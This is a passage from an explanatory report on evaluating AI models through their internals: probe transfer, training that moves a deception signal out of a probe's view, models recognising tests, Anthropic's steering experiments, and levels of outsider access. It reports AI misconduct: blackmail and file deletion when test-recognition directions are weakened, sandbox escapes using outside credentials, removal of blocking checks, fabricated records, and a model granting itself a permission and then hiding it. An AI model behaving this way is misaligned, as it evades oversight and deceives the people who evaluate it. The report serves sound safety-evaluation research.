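Transferred probes can also fail. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the maths probe from other models had an AUROC of 0.524, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 0.785. GPT-OSS-20B did encode the information, but in a different arrangement from the one the transferred probe had learned. Probes carried over well from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion, but not in the other direction. Bakker and Louizos leave predicting such failures to future work.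 For now, an evaluator has to check a transferred probe on labelled examples from the new model, even though the method's main attraction was avoiding that labelling.

These results also don't make internal figures comparable across models. If every score were 0.2 higher in a second model, the ranking and therefore the AUROC would be the same, but a threshold chosen on the first model would flag too many inputs. A probe score of 0.8 may therefore mean different things in the two models. The experiment also doesn't show that the probe adds predictive value, because the labels for unsafe replies came from a separate model that reads the text, and an outside evaluator could use that model directly.

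### Measures that become training targets

A measure can also stop working because developers train on it. Training loss is the most familiar case, since a network can bring it close to zero by memorising its training examples. Developers therefore also measure the loss on text they kept out of training.

Other internal measures can have the same problem. Suppose a model gives a deceptive answer whenever a₁ + a₂ is at least 1, where a₁ and a₂ are two activations, and a probe for deception reads only a₁. On some prompt, the activations are (1, 0), and the probe detects the deception. The developer then penalises high probe readings during training. The model could avoid the penalty by becoming honest, with activations of (0, 0), or by staying deceptive but shifting the signal to a₂, with activations of (0, 1). The probe reads zero in both cases, so the penalty doesn't favour honesty. If deception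 helps the model score well on the rest of its training, the second outcome is more likely.

Choosing between finished models has a milder effect. Suppose a developer trains 100 equally good models and measures each with a random error whose standard deviation is 2 points. The highest of the 100 readings is typically about 5 points above the average, so the chosen model looks about 5 points better than it is. Measuring that model again removes this error. Measuring again would not help with the penalised model, because its probe reading really is zero.

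Bakker and Louizos tested whether probes still work after ordinary retraining. They fitted safety probes to two Qwen2.5 models, trained the models further on examples of refusals, and reapplied the original probes. Anchor-based probes held up better than standard ones. But the training was not aimed at the probes, so the result does not show that they would still work after training designed to lower their readings.

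The best protection is to keep some measures out of training. A developer who has trained against one probe can also fit a new one afterwards, using fresh examples of honest and deceptive answers. In the example above, the new probe would find the signal in a₂. Refitting works only if the evaluator can get correct labels and the signal is still in a form that a probe can detect.

### What more measurement can cure

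Several of these difficulties come from measuring too few things. Testers can run modules on the same inputs and count how often they fail together. Missing records also account for part of the dependence on surroundings. When Wang, Fan and colleagues included the full configuration in their analysis, the unexplained share of the variation fell from 13.2 to 0.15 per cent. Researchers can find compensating parts by ablating parts together, and a common scale would remove differences of unit.

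The obstacle in these cases is the number of measurements needed. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Gong and colleagues' method needs only about two measurements per head, but it relies on earlier research that had identified the main heads. If a tester has to measure nearly every combination of parts in nearly every setting, testing the whole system takes less work.

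Other difficulties would remain even with unlimited measurements of the same kind. Tests on today's configurations can't show how a part will behave with a module that nobody has built yet. If two explanations agree on everything researchers can measure, more of those measurements can't decide between them. In compact proofs, knowing the size of each unexplained error more precisely doesn't show how the errors combine. If training has moved a signal to where a probe can't detect it, running the probe on more inputs will return the same low reading.

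## Who uses internal measurements to evaluate AI models today?

Anthropic examines the internals of its Claude models before release and publishes some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. It mainly wants to find out how far it can trust its behavioural tests, which have become harder to interpret because recent models often recognise them as tests.

### When a model recognises a test

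A test result predicts a model's behaviour in use only if the model behaves much the same in both settings. In open-weight models, Manek's probes could partly distinguish tests from real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI reports that each generation of its models detects tests more easily. The clues include synthetic data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Simulations that OpenAI builds from real conversations can also contain such clues.

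Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Infobae describes a study of six OpenAI models by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared the models' behaviour in a test of whether models respect warnings with behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test. Across the models, the written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones.

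The models' beliefs about what the test measured seemed to matter more. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 per cent when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. Hsu and Arnesen matched the test cases to real ones only roughly. They also didn't assign the inferences at random, so the cases that led to the wrong inference may have been harder anyway.

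An outside experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), found a difference in the other direction. It tested two Claude models on a task that offered a chance to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, from 34 to 7 per cent, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and telling a model about a test may not have the same effect as the model recognising the test unaided. But since the error can go either way, evaluators can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every test score.

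Developers sometimes abandon a test. Anthropic didn't publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from three families of extreme scenarios, including blackmail. In an explanation quoted by the software developer Willison, Anthropic said the model often wrote that the scenarios looked like tests. Because the scenarios were so similar, Anthropic assumed the model also recognised them as tests when it didn't write this, and no longer trusted the results.

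### What Anthropic changed inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Evaluators can discard transcripts in which a model mentions being tested, but this works only if the model says so whenever it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes how the company looked for recognition that the model doesn't express. The company first used a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer to compare an early post-training checkpoint with the finished model. On tests designed to tempt the model into harmful actions, several features related to fake or fictional material were among the ten whose activations had grown most.

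In one set of tests, Anthropic measured the features only on the prompts, before the model had written anything. The increase in those tests therefore couldn't have come from the model's own remarks about being tested.

A second comparison used the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. For each token, Anthropic calculated

amplified score = new score + α(new score − old score),

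where the old score comes from an earlier checkpoint or from the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. If a token scores 3 in the new model and 2 in the old one, setting α to 1 gives it a score of 4. This exaggerates whatever has changed between the models, so that rare new behaviours become frequent enough to study. The amplified model wrote more often, and earlier in its replies, that a scenario looked like a test.

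Anthropic then tested whether the internal patterns affected behaviour. It chose 14 directions in the activations. Ten were features from sparse autoencoders. It calculated the other four from pairs of prompts, for instance by taking the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracting those for "The following is a real scenario". While the model ran, the researchers weakened one direction at a time at every token:

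new activations = activations − s × direction,

where s is the strength of the change. They adjusted s by trial and error, because a weak change has no visible effect and a strong one produces nonsense. The results for three sets of tests were as follows:

| Test | Normal model: transcripts that mention a test | Normal model: harmful actions | Harmful actions with the most effective direction weakened |
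|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0 | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the synthetic temptations, weakening any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. For most directions, the model took harmful actions in 5 per cent of cases or fewer, and for some it took none. As a control, Anthropic weakened ten random features by the same amount. Mentions of tests fell by less and the model took no harmful actions, so the increase in harmful actions was not a general effect of disturbing the model that strongly.

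The smallest increases could be due to chance, since a model with no harmful actions in 100 trials may still have a true rate of up to 3 per cent. The highest rate is the largest from 14 attempts, so it probably overstates the true rate somewhat. Subtracting a direction can also reverse a signal instead of just removing it, so that the model processes the scenario as if it had evidence that the scenario was real. The experiment therefore doesn't show exactly what the model would do if it simply failed to notice a test.

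Anthropic discusses two other explanations. A direction might combine recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, so weakening it would weaken both, although nothing in the pairs of prompts refers to good or bad conduct. Alternatively, the change may have damaged the model's reasoning. In one transcript, the altered model deleted incriminating files as a routine task, without discussing whether it should. The normal model had refused, and its reply did not mention a test.

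The features were much less useful for prediction. Anthropic ran an earlier checkpoint ten times on each of the 100 synthetic prompts and tried to predict from four features which transcripts would contain harmful actions. Among transcripts that didn't mention a test, the predictions were better than chance but weak, and they were weaker when the researchers measured the features on the prompts alone. By Lee and colleagues' standards, the claim that these patterns influence behaviour is falsifiable but barely predictive. It is falsifiable because the random features could have had the same effect.

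Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. It found no evidence of a strategy to fool evaluators, and suggested that recognising a test may simply make the model's ethical principles more prominent. Even with the most effective changes, the finished model took harmful actions less often than Sonnet 4, whose rates were about 11 per cent on the synthetic temptations and over 40 per cent on sabotage. The company recommended making white-box audits a standard part of pre-release testing. It also wrote that even perfectly understanding how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not be enough, because evaluators still need to see it act in realistic ones.

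### Turning activations into words

Researchers must find a pattern before they can weaken it, and in 2025 they mostly looked for concepts they already suspected. Two methods from 2026 produce readable text instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

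The training that produces these descriptions doesn't directly reward them for being true or readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its February 2026 release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning it.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) took another approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic summarises in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). For each word in the model's vocabulary, their method finds the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to use that word later. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are active at any moment, even if the model never writes them.

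The researchers tested whether Claude's internal patterns affect its answer by swapping one pattern for another. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8. The pattern for "spider" is active while Claude produces this answer, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6.

They applied the method to a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before the model had written anything. Sonnet 4.5 normally never attempts blackmail in this scenario, but it sometimes did when they switched off these and similar patterns. This supports the system card's conclusion, using a different way of choosing what to change. Anthropic's summary doesn't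 include how often the blackmail occurred, so readers can't use it to estimate how much the original test understated the risk.

If this method finds no problem, that is weak evidence that there is none. The patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and much of its processing doesn't depend on them. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", Claude named the wrong language for a Spanish passage but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A harmful behaviour that worked the same way might not show up in the list of words.

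### How much weight internal evidence has carried

Anthropic regularly includes such measurements in its system cards. For the Claude Opus 4.5 card, from November 2025, Anthropic repeated the experiment of weakening signs of test recognition and monitored internal features in cases where the model had deceived by omission. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the company sampled transcripts during training and automatically searched them for features linked to deception, cheating and test recognition, according to hugobowne's notes on the card, *Section 4b*. hugobowne's *Section 4a* adds that Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before its own staff could use the model as an agent, and that the interpretability team took part in the review.

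Internal evidence has cast doubt on a behavioural measure at least once. Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5, which would normally make its results look more trustworthy. But thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's warning that further internal and external analysis suggested the model could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore treated the lower rate with caution.

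Internal readings have also changed how evaluators interpret a single action. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of Mythos Preview that inserted code to give itself a permission it lacked, then removed the code and described the removal as tidying up. Features that researchers had labelled "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time. The readings made an innocent explanation less likely, but the researchers already knew about the suspicious action, so the case doesn't show that the readings would have uncovered a problem in a transcript that looked normal.

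In other system cards, internal evidence has made little difference to the overall assessment. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modestly affected the model's behaviour so far.

The clearest change in a risk rating came from models' behaviour rather than from internal evidence. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card from May 2026, quotes Anthropic as rating the overall alignment risk very low. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". The company attributed this to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise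 tests more often than the company believes.

The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports how often internal readings connected the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews transcripts from automated behavioural audits, and a judge scores each one from 1 to 10, with 6 or more indicating such a connection. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5.

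cheema objects that the card hardly estimates how recognition changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This matters for reading the other results. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic also tested the model in over 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of them, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Part of this fall might be due to the model recognising the tests more often. The figure of 43 per cent can't show how large that part is, but weakening the relevant patterns in the same scenarios, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, would give an estimate.

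*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the evaluators for that card came mostly from the same model family as the model being tested. So their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

Anthropic has not published a formula for combining this evidence. Help Net Security says the company draws on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability alongside its tests. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic's risk ratings are ultimately based on an overall impression of the data. He agrees with the "low" rating for misalignment but wants the company to state what result would have crossed the next threshold for biological risks. In these documents, internal measurements supplement behavioural tests, and so far they have mostly affected how much Anthropic trusts a test result.

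### OpenAI and the outside testers

Infobae describes three ways OpenAI measures alignment. OpenAI runs fixed sets of tests, which are good for comparing models but vulnerable to models that reason about how they will be scored. It observes models' behaviour during training and use, including use by its own staff. It also gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. These agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user.

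All three methods work from what a model does or writes. Written reasoning, which Hsu and Arnesen used to detect test recognition, is a borderline case because it can show steps that the final answer leaves out. But it is still text the model writes, and it may not mention everything that affects the answer.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested Claude models before release. Anthropic reports that the institute asked Sonnet 4.5 to identify tests and found that it was not especially good at this compared with earlier models. That seems to conflict with the growth of the internal features. Anthropic thinks the model could probably recognise tests from early in post-training, and that further training made it more likely to do so unprompted. The features may therefore have measured how readily the model used the ability that the institute tested.

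METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has also examined several Claude models. Its work on Mythos 5.1 supported Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from the model automating AI research was low. That conclusion is about what the model can do, so it is a smaller problem if the model recognises that it is being tested, unless it deliberately underperforms.

### What an outside assessor can measure

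Anthropic can alter the activations of its own models, but most outsiders can't. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, distinguish four levels of access. The examples in the last column include measurements from earlier sections:

| Level | What the assessor gets | Examples of what this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Benchmarks, red-teaming, tests on unfamiliar data |
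| Grey-box | Also some internals, such as output probabilities or activations | Confidence scores, probes, sparse autoencoders |
| De facto white-box | Any procedure on the model, without copying its weights | Ablation, weakening a direction, retraining the model and testing it again |
| White-box | Full access | All of these, plus statistics of the weights on the assessor's own computers |

An assessor with a public interface can change the prompt, as peralice did, to see whether the behaviour changes. With access to activations, the assessor could also look for recognition that the model doesn't express. If allowed to alter the activations, the assessor could test whether that recognition affects behaviour.

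Tlaie and Farrell argue that most outside assessments are black-box and that these are insufficient. A developer's own reviewers have commercial reasons to reach a favourable result. Outside tests cannot cover every use, because a model may behave differently in each product built on it. Tlaie and Farrell acknowledge that risk is difficult to assess apart from the setting, so they go too far in claiming that inspecting the internals could reveal harmful abilities regardless of the setting. Their point about independence is stronger. When Anthropic reports that 43 per cent of transcripts show a certain internal pattern, an outsider without access to the model cannot repeat the measurement.

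Independent researchers can take internal measurements of models whose weights are public. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code, along with trained autoencoders for popular open models, and Anthropic released code for the method of Gurnee and colleagues. But results on an open model don't show what is happening inside a closed one.

Developers' main objection to deeper access is security. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and Tlaie and Farrell list hostile states among the possible thieves. An attacker might also tamper with an evaluation or extract confidential data. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer assessors to work at the developer's site, but think this is not yet feasible. For remote work, they recommend combining confidentiality agreements with technical protection, such as secure enclaves (isolated hardware that keeps data hidden from the rest of a computer).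 With de facto white-box access, the assessor sends a procedure to the developer's computers and receives only the results, which removes part of the conflict between access and security. The results can still reveal trade secrets, so someone has to check them before they leave the system.

Critics of compulsory outside assessment also say that the organisations and infrastructure it requires don't exist yet. Tlaie and Farrell reply that waiting would let weak practices become established, and suggest starting with the most advanced models and the riskiest uses.

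Tlaie and Farrell cite European law in other fields as a precedent for outside assessment of general-purpose AI. The Digital Services Act requires audits of very large online platforms, with access to source code and all relevant data. The Medical Device Regulation requires outside assessment of high-risk devices, which often includes a review of their algorithms and training data. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell found no universally recognised standard for secure and thorough outside assessment of general-purpose AI. They propose that national bodies, such as AI safety institutes, accredit the assessors, and that standards organisations write the technical rules for access.
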